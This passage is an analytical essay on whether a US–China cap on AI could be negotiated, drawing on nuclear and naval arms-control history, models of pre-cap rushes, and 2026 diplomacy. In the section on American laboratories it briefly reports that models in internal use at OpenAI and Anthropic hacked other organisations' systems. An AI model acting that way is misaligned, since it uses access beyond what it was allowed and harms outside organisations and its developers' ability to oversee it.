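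Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference between the failed freeze and SALT I to satellites. Satellites do explain why the two governments could do without inspectors. They also influenced what was limited. Satellites could see silos and submarines but could not reliably count missiles, so SALT I limited launchers, while Johnson's freeze would have limited missiles. Verification became adequate partly because negotiators chose a limit that existing tools could check.

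Parity explains the timing of the talks better than satellites do. If verification had been the only obstacle, serious talks could have started by 1967, but the Soviet Union waited until a freeze would no longer leave it far behind. Once the talks began, they still took two and a half years. Fearon finds that the main disputes were over missile defence sites and which missiles to count, as one would expect in a war of attrition between states that can already monitor each other.

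Cost and politics were changing too. In 1967 McNamara announced that the United States would build a missile defence system, which gave Moscow a new reason to want limits. Missile defences were expensive, and in 1969 the American system survived in the Senate by a single vote. Nixon was also trying to improve relations with Moscow, and the Vietnam War was making military spending unpopular.

New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which summarises a later book by Vaynman, offers a more general political explanation: a change of leader or social unrest can create uncertainty that makes arms control possible. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both governments have to be open to a deal before it is worth asking how to enforce one. So much was changing at once that nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed. But the years after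 1967 are fairly good evidence that a laggard may keep waiting even after its rival can count the laggard's weapons.

### The lead that Washington kept

A country in the lead does not always try to freeze its advantage, although Johnson's proposal might suggest that it does. The United States did not try to freeze its lead in multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which allow one missile to send each of its warheads to a different target. It began flight tests in August 1968 and deployed the first missiles with MIRVs in June 1970. The Soviet Union did not flight-test its own until 1973.

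At the SALT talks in April 1970, the United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs if the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections, a condition it was almost certain to refuse. The ban would have stopped the Soviet Union before it had tested a system, while the United States would have kept what it had learned from its own tests. Moscow offered to ban production and deployment but allow testing, so that it could catch up. Each government proposed the ban that suited its own position, and SALT I left MIRVs unrestricted.

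Verification was partly a real difficulty, because satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. But the United States could observe Soviet flight tests from outside the country, and it might have settled for a ban on the tests. Instead it kept its lead and continued deployment. Its negotiators may have insisted on inspections because they needed them, because they expected the Soviets to refuse, or both.

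Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapon in which the Soviet Union led. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) similarly argues that the missile defence treaty Nixon signed alongside the limits on launchers combined the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage. A leader that expects to extend its lead in one technology may try to freeze another.

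The advantage did not last, because by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was putting MIRVs on missiles that were larger than most American ones and could carry more warheads. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later said he wished he had thought harder about a world in which both sides had MIRVs. A MIRV ban in 1970 might have served the United States better than a lead of about five years.

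### China and nuclear limits

China has refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear arsenal even though tools for checking such limits have existed for decades. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. It expired on 5 February 2026. China's foreign ministry regretted this but said China's nuclear forces were on a totally different scale from those of the United States and Russia, and China would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. China has roughly 600 warheads and is building more, while the other two have over 5,000 each, counting retired ones.

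We would expect this from a country that is behind but catching up and fears a freeze. A common ceiling should appeal to it more than a freeze would. A ceiling at New START's level would have let China more than double its arsenal, but Beijing has shown no interest in that either. It may not want to decide how many weapons it will need, and it argues that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut them first.

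Secrecy may also explain China's position. A small nuclear force is safer if an enemy does not know where all of it is, so inspections could endanger China's force more than American or Russian forces. Coe and Vaynman's argument would then apply even though the inspection methods are ready and well tested. But China's stated reason is the size of its arsenal, which better inspection methods would not change.

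Some American critics think Beijing's view of AI is the reverse. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants limits on AI because it is behind and limits would slow its rivals. They also believe that China intends to cheat and that verifying such a government's compliance is almost impossible.

China is behind in both fields, so being behind cannot by itself explain why a country would seek limits on one technology and refuse them on another. The concessions a country expects to make may matter more. If Dodge and Hochberg are right about China's intentions, working verification would make an AI agreement much less appealing to Beijing, and China might begin to stall only once the tools were ready.

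## Does the prospect of a binding cap set off a rush?

A *rush* is faster development or stockpiling before a cap takes effect. Both countries can keep building and buying during the talks. A freeze preserves whatever each side holds on a certain date, so anything a country adds before that date is worth more than usual, because it keeps the gain for as long as the freeze lasts and its rival is not allowed to match it.

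Suppose a country is building large data centres and a five-year freeze will forbid opening new ones. A site that opens just before the freeze gains five years of use that it would lose by missing the deadline. If the government thinks the freeze has only a 20 per cent chance of holding, rushing to open a site in time gains one extra year of use on average. If working verification raises that chance to 90 per cent, the average gain is four and a half years. A government that expects to evade the freeze has less need to hurry, because it can keep building in secret.

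The more notice a country has, the more it can speed up construction. Suppose a crash programme saves one month of construction for every two months of notice. A year's notice then lets the country open six sites that would otherwise have missed the deadline, and four months' notice lets it open two. The country will hurry only if the extra use is worth more than the cost of hurrying.

| Cost of hurrying one site | Sites hurried: 20% chance, 12 months' notice | Sites hurried: 90% chance, 12 months' notice | Sites hurried: 90% chance, 4 months' notice |
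|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year of its use | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Two years of its use | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Five years of its use | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When hurrying is easy, countries rush even if they doubt the cap will bind, and ready verification reduces the rush if it shortens the warning they get before the cap takes effect. Countries that find it harder to hurry ignore a cap they doubt, but ready verification gives them a reason to rush by making the cap credible. The rush is largest when verification tools work but talks drag on. This could well happen, because a country that is behind but catching up may respond to ready tools by signing later.

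Advance notice of a cap may be too short for a company to build a chip factory, which takes years, but long enough to buy chips or finish a training run, which can take weeks or months. A training rush would also be dangerous in itself, since a developer with a deadline has a reason to cut safety testing short.

Poor verification encourages a different kind of preparation, hiding chips before the first count. Better tools for finding undeclared sites would make hiding chips less attractive and building openly more attractive.

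### Would the leader rush too?

Under a freeze on chip stocks, or a ratio based on them, both sides have a reason to add chips during the talks, and the leader can probably add more. In the earlier example, the United States has 75 units and China has 15. If the United States added 30 units during the talks and China added 3, the ratio would rise from five to one to nearly six to one. If both stocks grew by 40 per cent, the ratio would not change, and each side would have paid for extra chips without gaining an advantage. But neither side could safely hold back without knowing that the other would too.

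A common ceiling gives the laggard much less reason to hurry, because the laggard can keep advancing after it signs. The leader might still rush if negotiators were going to set the ceiling at the level of its best model, or if models already in use could stay in use, as MIRI's draft agreement would allow.

### Rushing for a better bargaining position

A country may rush even when the cap will not depend on what it holds, because its holdings also affect how it would fare if the talks fail. Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, model this problem for pollution, with two regions that choose their environmental policies now and negotiate limits later. A region that builds coal-fired power stations today will find it expensive to cut pollution later, so its rival has to believe it would pollute heavily without a deal.

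Two motives push each region towards laxer policies before the talks. Let α be the region's share of whatever an agreement gains, and let c be the harm that each unit of its pollution does to the other region. One more unit of laxity then brings the region

- α × c × (the resulting rise in its pollution if talks fail), and
- (1 − α) × (the value of laxity without a deal − its value with a deal).

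Beccherle and Tirole call the first of these motives *brinkmanship*. The region makes a failure to agree worse for its rival so that it gets more out of a deal, and it gains most from this when it has a lot of bargaining power. The other motive is strongest for a region with little bargaining power, which can expect a deal to leave it only slightly better off than no deal and so prepares as though there won't be one.

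In one version of Beccherle and Tirole's model, each region can sell permits now that allow companies to pollute later. In an example with two identical regions, the permit price in each is 100 minus that region's pollution, each unit of pollution costs each region 20, and each government values a dollar of revenue at $1.50. The model's formulas imply that the prospect of later talks leads each region to sell 40 permits in advance.

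| | Pollution in each region |
|---|---|
| Binding deal now | 55 |
| No talks, now or later | 65 |
| Talks later, which fail | 75 |
| Talks later, which succeed | 65 |

If neither region had ever expected to negotiate, pollution would have reached 65. The later deal would look like a success because it cuts pollution from 75, but it only brings it to that same level.

The cancellation is exact only under particular assumptions. In another of Beccherle and Tirole's examples, regions replace dirty equipment. The regions invest as little before the talks as they would if they expected none, but the later deal still reduces pollution. Throughout the model, delayed talks leave more pollution after the agreement than an immediate deal would.

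Applied to AI, the model suggests that both sides would rush. A leader in a strong bargaining position could build data centres to make its rival more afraid of the talks failing. A laggard in a weak position would build them because it expected to need them. The rush depends largely on whether the talks have to wait. Beccherle and Tirole list several causes of delay, including the lack of reliable ways to measure emissions. Ready verification would remove the equivalent cause in AI, leaving both sides less time to manoeuvre. It would not prevent delay if one government was waiting for the other to lose an election, which is also on their list.

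### Fishing before the Phoenix Islands closure

The most careful measurement of a rush comes from a fishing ban in the Pacific. On 1 January 2015, Kiribati closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a stretch of ocean about the size of California, to commercial fishing. In *The blue paradox*, McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019) used satellite data on individual boats to study fishing before the closure. The earliest public mention they could find of a possible full closure dates from September 2013, so fishers had up to 16 months' notice.

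An increase in fishing could have had many other causes, so McDermott and colleagues compared the area with the waters around Kiribati's other two island chains, 500 to 1,000 kilometres away. The same national rules applied there, and boats caught mostly the same kinds of tuna. From January 2012 to August 2013, fishing in the two areas followed almost the same trend. It then rose in the Phoenix Islands but not in the comparison area. McDermott and colleagues estimate the increase at 130 per cent and calculate that the extra fishing equalled all the fishing the ban prevented in its first year and a half.

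Fleets tended to increase their fishing in proportion to how much they already fished there. South Korean boats fished the most both before and during the surge. This suggests that those with the most capacity in place can rush the most, though fishing fleets do not negotiate with one another over the terms of a closure.

Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues reject this explanation. They attribute the surge to a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, and point out that fishing also increased in other countries' waters and on the high seas. McDermott and colleagues had adjusted for sea surface temperature and found the same pattern. That answers part of the objection, but an El Niño can also move tuna from one area to another, which temperature alone may not capture. The comparison area makes a rush plausible but does not prove it, and the 130 per cent figure could include some fishing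 that would have happened anyway.

### The battleship Mutsu

At the Washington naval conference, a dispute over whether one Japanese battleship had met the deadline nearly upset the agreement. On the opening day, 12 November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three main naval powers stop building large warships and scrap most of those under construction. His proposal, printed with the opening speeches in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), listed the Mutsu as "launched" and among the ships to be scrapped. But the Japanese navy had commissioned it on 24 October, 19 days before the conference opened.

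Japan finished the Mutsu behind schedule, although the dates look suspicious. A list of Japanese ships in Hansard (1921), the record of the British Parliament, shows that in February Britain expected Japan to complete the ship in the middle of the year. The United States did not ask the other powers about a conference until 8 July, according to the American delegates' report, also titled *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*. Japan had therefore planned the ship long before it knew of any limit. The navy may have hurried the last few weeks of work, but the Mutsu is better evidence of a dispute over the baseline than of a rush.

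That fight changed the treaty. Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, pleaded to keep the Mutsu because people at home felt strongly about it, according to a press report of 14 December in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. Hughes replied that the United States and Britain would then have to build too. In the end Japan kept the Mutsu and scrapped an older ship, the United States completed two more battleships, and Britain built two new ones and scrapped four old ones. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, Japan's refusal to give up the Mutsu led to five battleships in the final treaty that Hughes had not meant to allow.

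Britain is a clearer case of preparing for the talks. It formalised orders for four huge warships a few weeks before the conference. According to Navy General Board, historians agree that it did so only to have something to trade, and the Treasury never intended to pay for them. Hughes's proposal still counted them as 172,000 of the 583,375 tons Britain would give up. In Beccherle and Tirole's model, regions sell permits for the same purpose, but Britain's orders were cheaper because it didn't have to build the ships.

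The United States had much more to trade. Hughes offered to scrap 15 unfinished ships on which the country had already spent more than $330 million. But they were part of a 1916 programme, so Washington had not ordered them with this conference in mind.

Four months passed between the American inquiry and Hughes's speech. The Mutsu had taken almost three and a half years to build, so in four months a navy could only finish a battleship that was nearly ready or order a new one. A similar period of notice would allow a much bigger rush in AI, where four months is long enough to buy chips and complete a large training run.

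### Nuclear tests before a deadline

Governments knew about the limits in two nuclear treaties long before they took effect. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but only from 31 March 1976. That left almost 21 months for larger explosions. The United States carried out several in the first three months of 1976, the last one two weeks before the deadline.

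Both countries had large test programmes before the treaty, so some of these explosions would have happened anyway. But the treaty gave them a reason to test their biggest designs first. A rush like this may show up more in the order of the tests than in their number.

France and China behaved differently before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature on 24 September 1996. France had suspended its tests in 1992. In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced a final series of up to eight, after which France would sign a complete ban. France carried out six between September 1995 and January 1996 and then stopped. The French military had wanted more tests since the suspension, partly to gather data for computer simulations that would replace them. It wanted them before there was a deadline, but the approaching ban explains why France carried them out when it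 did.

China conducted two nuclear tests a year in 1994, 1995 and 1996, the last on 29 July 1996, just before the test ban treaty. Its last tests continued an established pace, though they might look like a rush if counted only from 1995. China had conducted far fewer tests than the United States or the Soviet Union, so an approaching limit does not always make the side that is behind move faster.

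### Stockpiling before export controls

Chinese companies have already had to prepare for limits on AI hardware, though Washington imposed those limits without Beijing's consent. In 2023 the largest Chinese internet companies ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's AI chips before the United States tightened its export rules that October. In 2024 Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, before the United States restricted its export in December. Chinese chipmakers also bought unusually large amounts of foreign manufacturing equipment as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restricted sales.

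These purchases are consistent with a rush, but nobody has compared them with purchases by a group of buyers who faced no controls, as McDermott and colleagues did for fishing. Demand for AI chips was rising everywhere in those years. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that China would probably have expanded its chip production on a massive scale whatever the United States did, and that the controls mainly changed which chipmaking tools it bought.

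Allen describes one case in which fear of controls clearly came before the controls themselves. In 2019 Yangtze Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese memory maker, began replacing its American suppliers, and more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this full time. No significant American controls applied to the company at the time. It was responding to what had happened to others, especially the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, which the United States had cut off from American parts in 2018. Finding new suppliers takes longer than stockpiling parts, but the protection lasts longer.

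A negotiated cap would change these incentives. Export controls limit what China can buy but leave it free to use what it already has, so a stockpile keeps its full value. Under a cap, inspectors might count the stockpile, and the terms might require China to switch some of it off. China would also have a say in the cap's date and baseline, and would get limits on American AI in return.

Export controls also give only the buyer a reason to rush, whereas a negotiated freeze would give American companies one too. Washington could slow a Chinese rush by tightening its controls during the talks, but Beijing has less power over American chip supplies. If Chinese leaders expected tighter controls, they might tell their companies to stock up before agreeing to talk.

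### How could negotiators prevent a rush?

A *backdated baseline* counts what each side held on some earlier date, so later additions don't increase its allowance. Hughes used one for smaller warships. His proposal would have let each navy finish ships whose construction had begun by 11 November 1921, the day before he spoke, but a navy already at its limit could start no more except as replacements. In a telegram to the American ambassador in Tokyo, published by the US State Department, he said that for the largest ships he had counted unfinished ones according to how much of the work was done, which reduced the reward for finishing a ship just in time.

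Backdating a cap works only if somebody kept a reliable record. Inspectors who arrive in 2028 cannot easily establish how many chips China had in 2027, especially if smugglers supplied some of them. The two governments could reduce this problem by exchanging chip counts before they agree on any limit. Capability is even harder to backdate, because researchers will remember how they trained a model even if their company deletes it.

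The side that has gained more since the baseline will also object. If the United States' stock grew from 75 to 110 units during the talks and China's from 15 to 25, backdating would require the United States to switch off 35 units and China 10. Japan's refusal to give up the Mutsu shows how hard it is to enforce a date against a country that has just finished something it values. If governments expect the baseline to be the first day of talks, they may rush to expand their stocks before that day and delay the talks until they have finished.

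An *interim standstill*, in which both sides stop expanding while they negotiate, would address the rush directly. Ready verification makes it much more practical because inspectors could start at once. But a standstill freezes both sides in place, so the laggard would have to start by accepting the terms it may have hoped to improve. A leader that expects to end up with a common ceiling would then have a strong reason to prolong the talks, since it would keep its lead until they ended. An expiry date would limit this, but the rush would return if the date passed without a deal.

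Countries can also prepare in secret during a standstill. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 with a large series of tests that it must have been preparing for months, and the United States resumed two weeks later. In AI, a country could observe a standstill on training while it finished the data centres for its next models.

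Beccherle and Tirole suggest that countries that cannot yet agree on an ambitious climate treaty should at least limit the sale of future permits and the saving of unused ones. They argue that regions that expect to negotiate later issue too many permits for later use, which raises future pollution. An AI equivalent might be a temporary limit on storing chips that no data centre is ready to use. Both governments might accept this more readily than a full standstill because it would leave ordinary development alone, but it would stop only the most obvious stockpiling.

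*Immediate entry into force* removes the wait between signing and compliance, which can be long. The naval powers signed their treaty on 6 February 1922 and deposited their ratifications on 17 August 1923, according to Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had a delay written into it. With verification tools ready, two governments could apply an AI cap provisionally from the day they signed. This would not stop a rush during the talks, which could last much longer than ratification. McDermott and colleagues recommend shortening the design period for marine reserves for this reason, but a regulator can do that on its own, while faster AI talks would require both rivals to want them.

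A surprise proposal can also shorten the notice. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how the other delegates expected a speech of welcome from Hughes, who stunned them with a detailed list of ships to scrap. They had known since the summer that a conference was coming, but not which ships would count. An American president could propose a cap on chips with that day's stocks as the baseline, though Beijing would probably suspect that Washington had chosen the day to suit itself.

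Finally, a cap could *ignore existing holdings* and give both sides the same limit. Building extra chips would then earn no extra allowance, which would remove the main reason to rush. But an equal limit is the hardest for the leader to accept, because the leader would have to switch off the most chips. Negotiators could instead base the limits on something neither side can change quickly, such as population or the size of the economy. Population would give China about four times the American allowance, while economic output at market exchange rates would favour the United States, so the two sides would then argue over which formula to use.

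Even an equal limit would leave the motive Beccherle and Tirole describe for building up chips, because a country with more chips will do better if the talks fail and can ask for more in return for giving them up. Requiring countries to destroy surplus chips instead of storing them would at least prevent their use in a later breakout. But it would also make the sacrifice permanent for the country with the most chips, which would then demand more in return for signing.

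## What have the United States and China done so far?

The United States and China are still far from arguing over baselines. Since 2024, their officials have discussed AI in Geneva and New York, and their presidents have raised it at four summits. None of the published results includes a cap or a proposal for one.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technology and security officials from the National Security Council and the State Department, while China's delegation came from the foreign ministry department that handles North America. Geopolitechs' *A few thoughts on the first Sino-US intergovernmental dialogue on AI* infers that Washington wanted a professional exchange about AI risks and that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relationship with the United States. China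 argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI and, according to American participants, also used the talks to contest export controls. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", as Xu and Yang (2024) reported in China Daily, but it produced no substantive agreement.

That August, China's foreign policy chief, Wang Yi, met the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing. The Chinese press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, mentioned a second round of AI talks. In November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The understanding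 covers one use of AI and leaves both countries free to build whatever models they like, so neither had to consider how it would affect the gap between them.

The Geneva channel did not continue after the American presidency changed hands in January 2025. Asia Society mainly blames how the channel was staffed, because the generalist diplomats and security officials who ran it lacked both the technical capacity to assess frontier models and authority over them.

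### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The White House had published its own results on 17 May in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet addressed to American workers, farmers and industry. Asia Society notes that Washington issued no statement to match China's on AI.

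China was the first to announce AI talks, which suggests it was not trying to avoid them. But agreeing to talk commits China to very little, and a long dialogue without a proposal can be a way of stalling.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The talks took four months to begin. According to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at the start of September at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed a set of principles for emerging technologies. Officials expected formal AI talks in mid-September. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, mentions a contradictory report that the talks would not happen.

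The American agenda was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the US side, wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Center for American Progress cites a Reuters report that the US had also suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Neither idea would have slowed anyone's development of AI.

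On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Xinhua's report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade and has only one sentence on AI, which gives no details.

After Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the two governments announced the same two results on AI: a dialogue about its risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These are the seventh of eight items in China's list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House added that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's list calls it AI throughout. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*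 that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Greer said the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). Trump said he would leave AI regulation exactly where it was. According to China's account, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

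### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described a slightly larger agenda on 10 November. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes a speech in which he said he expected the two governments to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI. In it, Xi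 says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". Xinhua's account mentions neither these guardrails nor the dialogue and the incident channel that the two governments had announced in September.

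| Summit in 2026 | Results on AI that both governments announced | Results that only one announced |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | None | China: an agreement to hold government talks on AI |
| Washington, September | A dialogue and an incident channel | United States: an agreement to call AI "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November | None | United States: humans involved in military decisions that use AI |

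### Has Washington tried to freeze its lead?

The bargaining theory's simplest prediction is that the leader proposes a freeze and the laggard stalls. The United States has done nearly the opposite. On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Later that month Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership.

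These objections differ. If China's refusal is the obstacle, a believable Chinese offer would remove it, but a president who mainly wants to stay ahead might turn down even an offer he believed. The Center for American Progress also gives Bessent's remark a hopeful reading, in which Chinese cooperation changes the American position, and a gloomier one, in which it doesn't. Bessent was predicting a refusal rather than reporting one, since there is no public sign that Washington has asked China to pause.

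Trump's objection makes sense if he expects an agreement to set the same limit for both countries, or if he expects the American lead to grow. The leading country has reason to seek a freeze only if it expects its lead to shrink and thinks it can get the other side to agree to one.

American chip policy doesn't look like preparation for a freeze either. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* says Trump weakened policies meant to slow China's technological progress and let American companies sell it more advanced chips, as long as the US government received a share of the revenue. A government that hoped to freeze chip stocks at their present ratio, or to widen the lead first as McGuire proposes, would want China to have fewer chips. The sales may have changed little in practice, since the licensed chips were still not moving in mid-September, according to *The last Trump-Xi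 AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

Washington then tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new curbs could strain the countries' improved relationship. Loosening controls and then tightening them suggests that trade bargaining has influenced chip policy at least as much as any plan for the AI gap between the two countries.

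### What do Chinese officials and scholars want?

Chinese leaders talk more readily than American ones about controlling AI, but they seldom say what the controls would be. When Xi launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new international body promoted by Beijing, he called for AI to be "secure and controllable" and always under human control. Some experts took this as a hint that China might restrict its own open-weight models if they created security problems. But Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited by the Center for American Progress, notes that Chinese writers use "loss of control" in many senses, so the two governments could agree on the phrase and still disagree about what to prevent.

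Beijing's terms are clearer from a post that the state broadcaster, China Central Television, published shortly before the September talks. Many observers took it as a list of conditions. The first was that the two sides distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. This comes close to saying that a limit on AI could be a disguised attempt to contain China, and Beijing makes the same complaint about export controls. But China has not ruled out limits. The Center for American Progress quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

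The second condition was that the United States prove that any rules would bind its own companies. The post singled out Anthropic and suggested that Washington first investigate such companies and subject them to third-party audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of this condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. That assessment seems generous, since these are the actions of individual states. The federal government reviews new American models but keeps the rules for doing so secret, which would not reassure Beijing.

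Chinese scholars have mostly suggested starting with dangers that neither country wants. In January 2025 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the government might not be ready to discuss AI risks very directly, and that academics and think tanks should go ahead without it. Tsinghua CISS, the security centre where Xiao is deputy director, recommends beginning with misuse by non-state actors, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons. A document from the centre warns that amid deep mistrust, one power could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation by the other.

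Unofficial talks have gone into more detail. In Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, experts from both countries report working through specific scenarios to agree on what "loss of control" means. In a commentary published after the Beijing summit, Fudan University (2026) considers the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising.

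None of these scholars endorses or attacks a cap. It is hard to tell from their support for cooperation against terrorists and hackers whether they would accept a freeze or insist on a common ceiling. They also work at state universities, where they have reason not to go far beyond official policy.

### Does China want limits in order to slow its rivals?

The demand that Washington regulate its own companies first is consistent with Dodge and Hochberg's view that China wants limits to slow its rivals, since early rules would then fall on the country that is ahead. The demand could also be more defensive. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese Communist Party, confident that it can control its own developers, may worry most about an American company rushing out a model nobody can control. If so, the party would want limits on American companies even if it had no plan to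 cheat.

But China has passed up an obvious chance to slow its rival. In September, Trump and Xi both rebuffed calls from prominent people in the American AI industry for a slower pace, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). If Beijing's main aim were to slow American AI by treaty, Xi could have welcomed those calls and challenged Trump to do the same. Perhaps he expected any slowdown to bind China too, or doubted that Trump would agree. Either way, China's record so far fits Dodge and Hochberg's account no better than it fits a government that wants AI to be safe in principle but has not decided what it would give up for that.

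### The American laboratories

American AI companies have gone further than their government. In July OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models still in internal use had hacked other organisations' systems. Both companies paused training on their new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter did not specify how this should be done.

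Anthropic said the world would benefit from having a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that the best way forward included coordinating to slow future development as needed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him. Altman has also called for a deal between the United States and China.

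Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed American legislation that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks. A purely American law would not slow Chinese companies directly, so each wait could shorten the American lead by up to three months.

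Companies have their own reasons to prefer coordination, since one that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to competitors. Their proposals also depend much more on verification than the government's do. An incident hotline can work without verification tools, but a company that will slow down only if its rivals do the same needs working tools to check that they have.

Their support may not help much in Beijing. Anthropic openly opposes helping China catch up, and Chinese state television treats the company as an example of what Washington should investigate. Chinese officials could see a cap that Anthropic recommends as part of the technological competition they want to keep out of the talks.

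### Why is there no cap yet?

Chinese stalling is the explanation that best fits the nuclear record. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, May 2026) judged that Xi seemed to be buying time and trying to forestall new tariffs and export controls, but it was describing the whole relationship, not talks on an AI cap. Beijing may well welcome a delay, since more time would let Chinese companies narrow the gap and stockpile chips. But while China has openly refused to negotiate nuclear limits, nobody is known to have offered it an AI limit. It is hard to call China the cause of the delay when the United States has not made a proposal either.

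There is much better evidence of American reluctance, because Trump and Bessent have both stated it in public. The reluctance could be partly for show. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts Trump's public rejection of guardrails with what officials were discussing in private. Still, the modest results of those discussions are consistent with the public position.

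Distrust would also produce modest results. Each government already accuses the other of bad faith, Washington over the copying of American models and Beijing over export controls. Brookings recommends that the two sides start with regular exchanges of information about risks, without bargaining, and take up red lines and limits on model releases only after they have rebuilt a minimum of trust. This approach would produce first steps like an incident channel and an exchange of testing methods. For the first year or two, a government building trust in good faith would look the same as one that was stalling.

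Asia Society emphasises a more practical problem, which it calls the expertise-authority gap. In the United States, CAISI knows the most about testing models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. The White House pushed out CAISI's new director in April 2026 after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the agency to pause publishing evaluations. Bessent leads the talks from the Treasury, which has few staff for them and little history in AI policy. China has many agencies with an interest in AI but none with clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models. Asia Society expects that building even a loose set of arrangements between the two countries will take at least one to two years.

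This explains why little can follow a summit that ends with an agreement to talk. It explains less convincingly why neither president has asked for a cap. The US government has acted quickly when it wanted to control American models. In 2026 it used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models. Negotiating a cap with a rival and checking that the rival complies would need far more expertise than blocking a release, but a president who wanted a cap could at least have told officials to start preparing.

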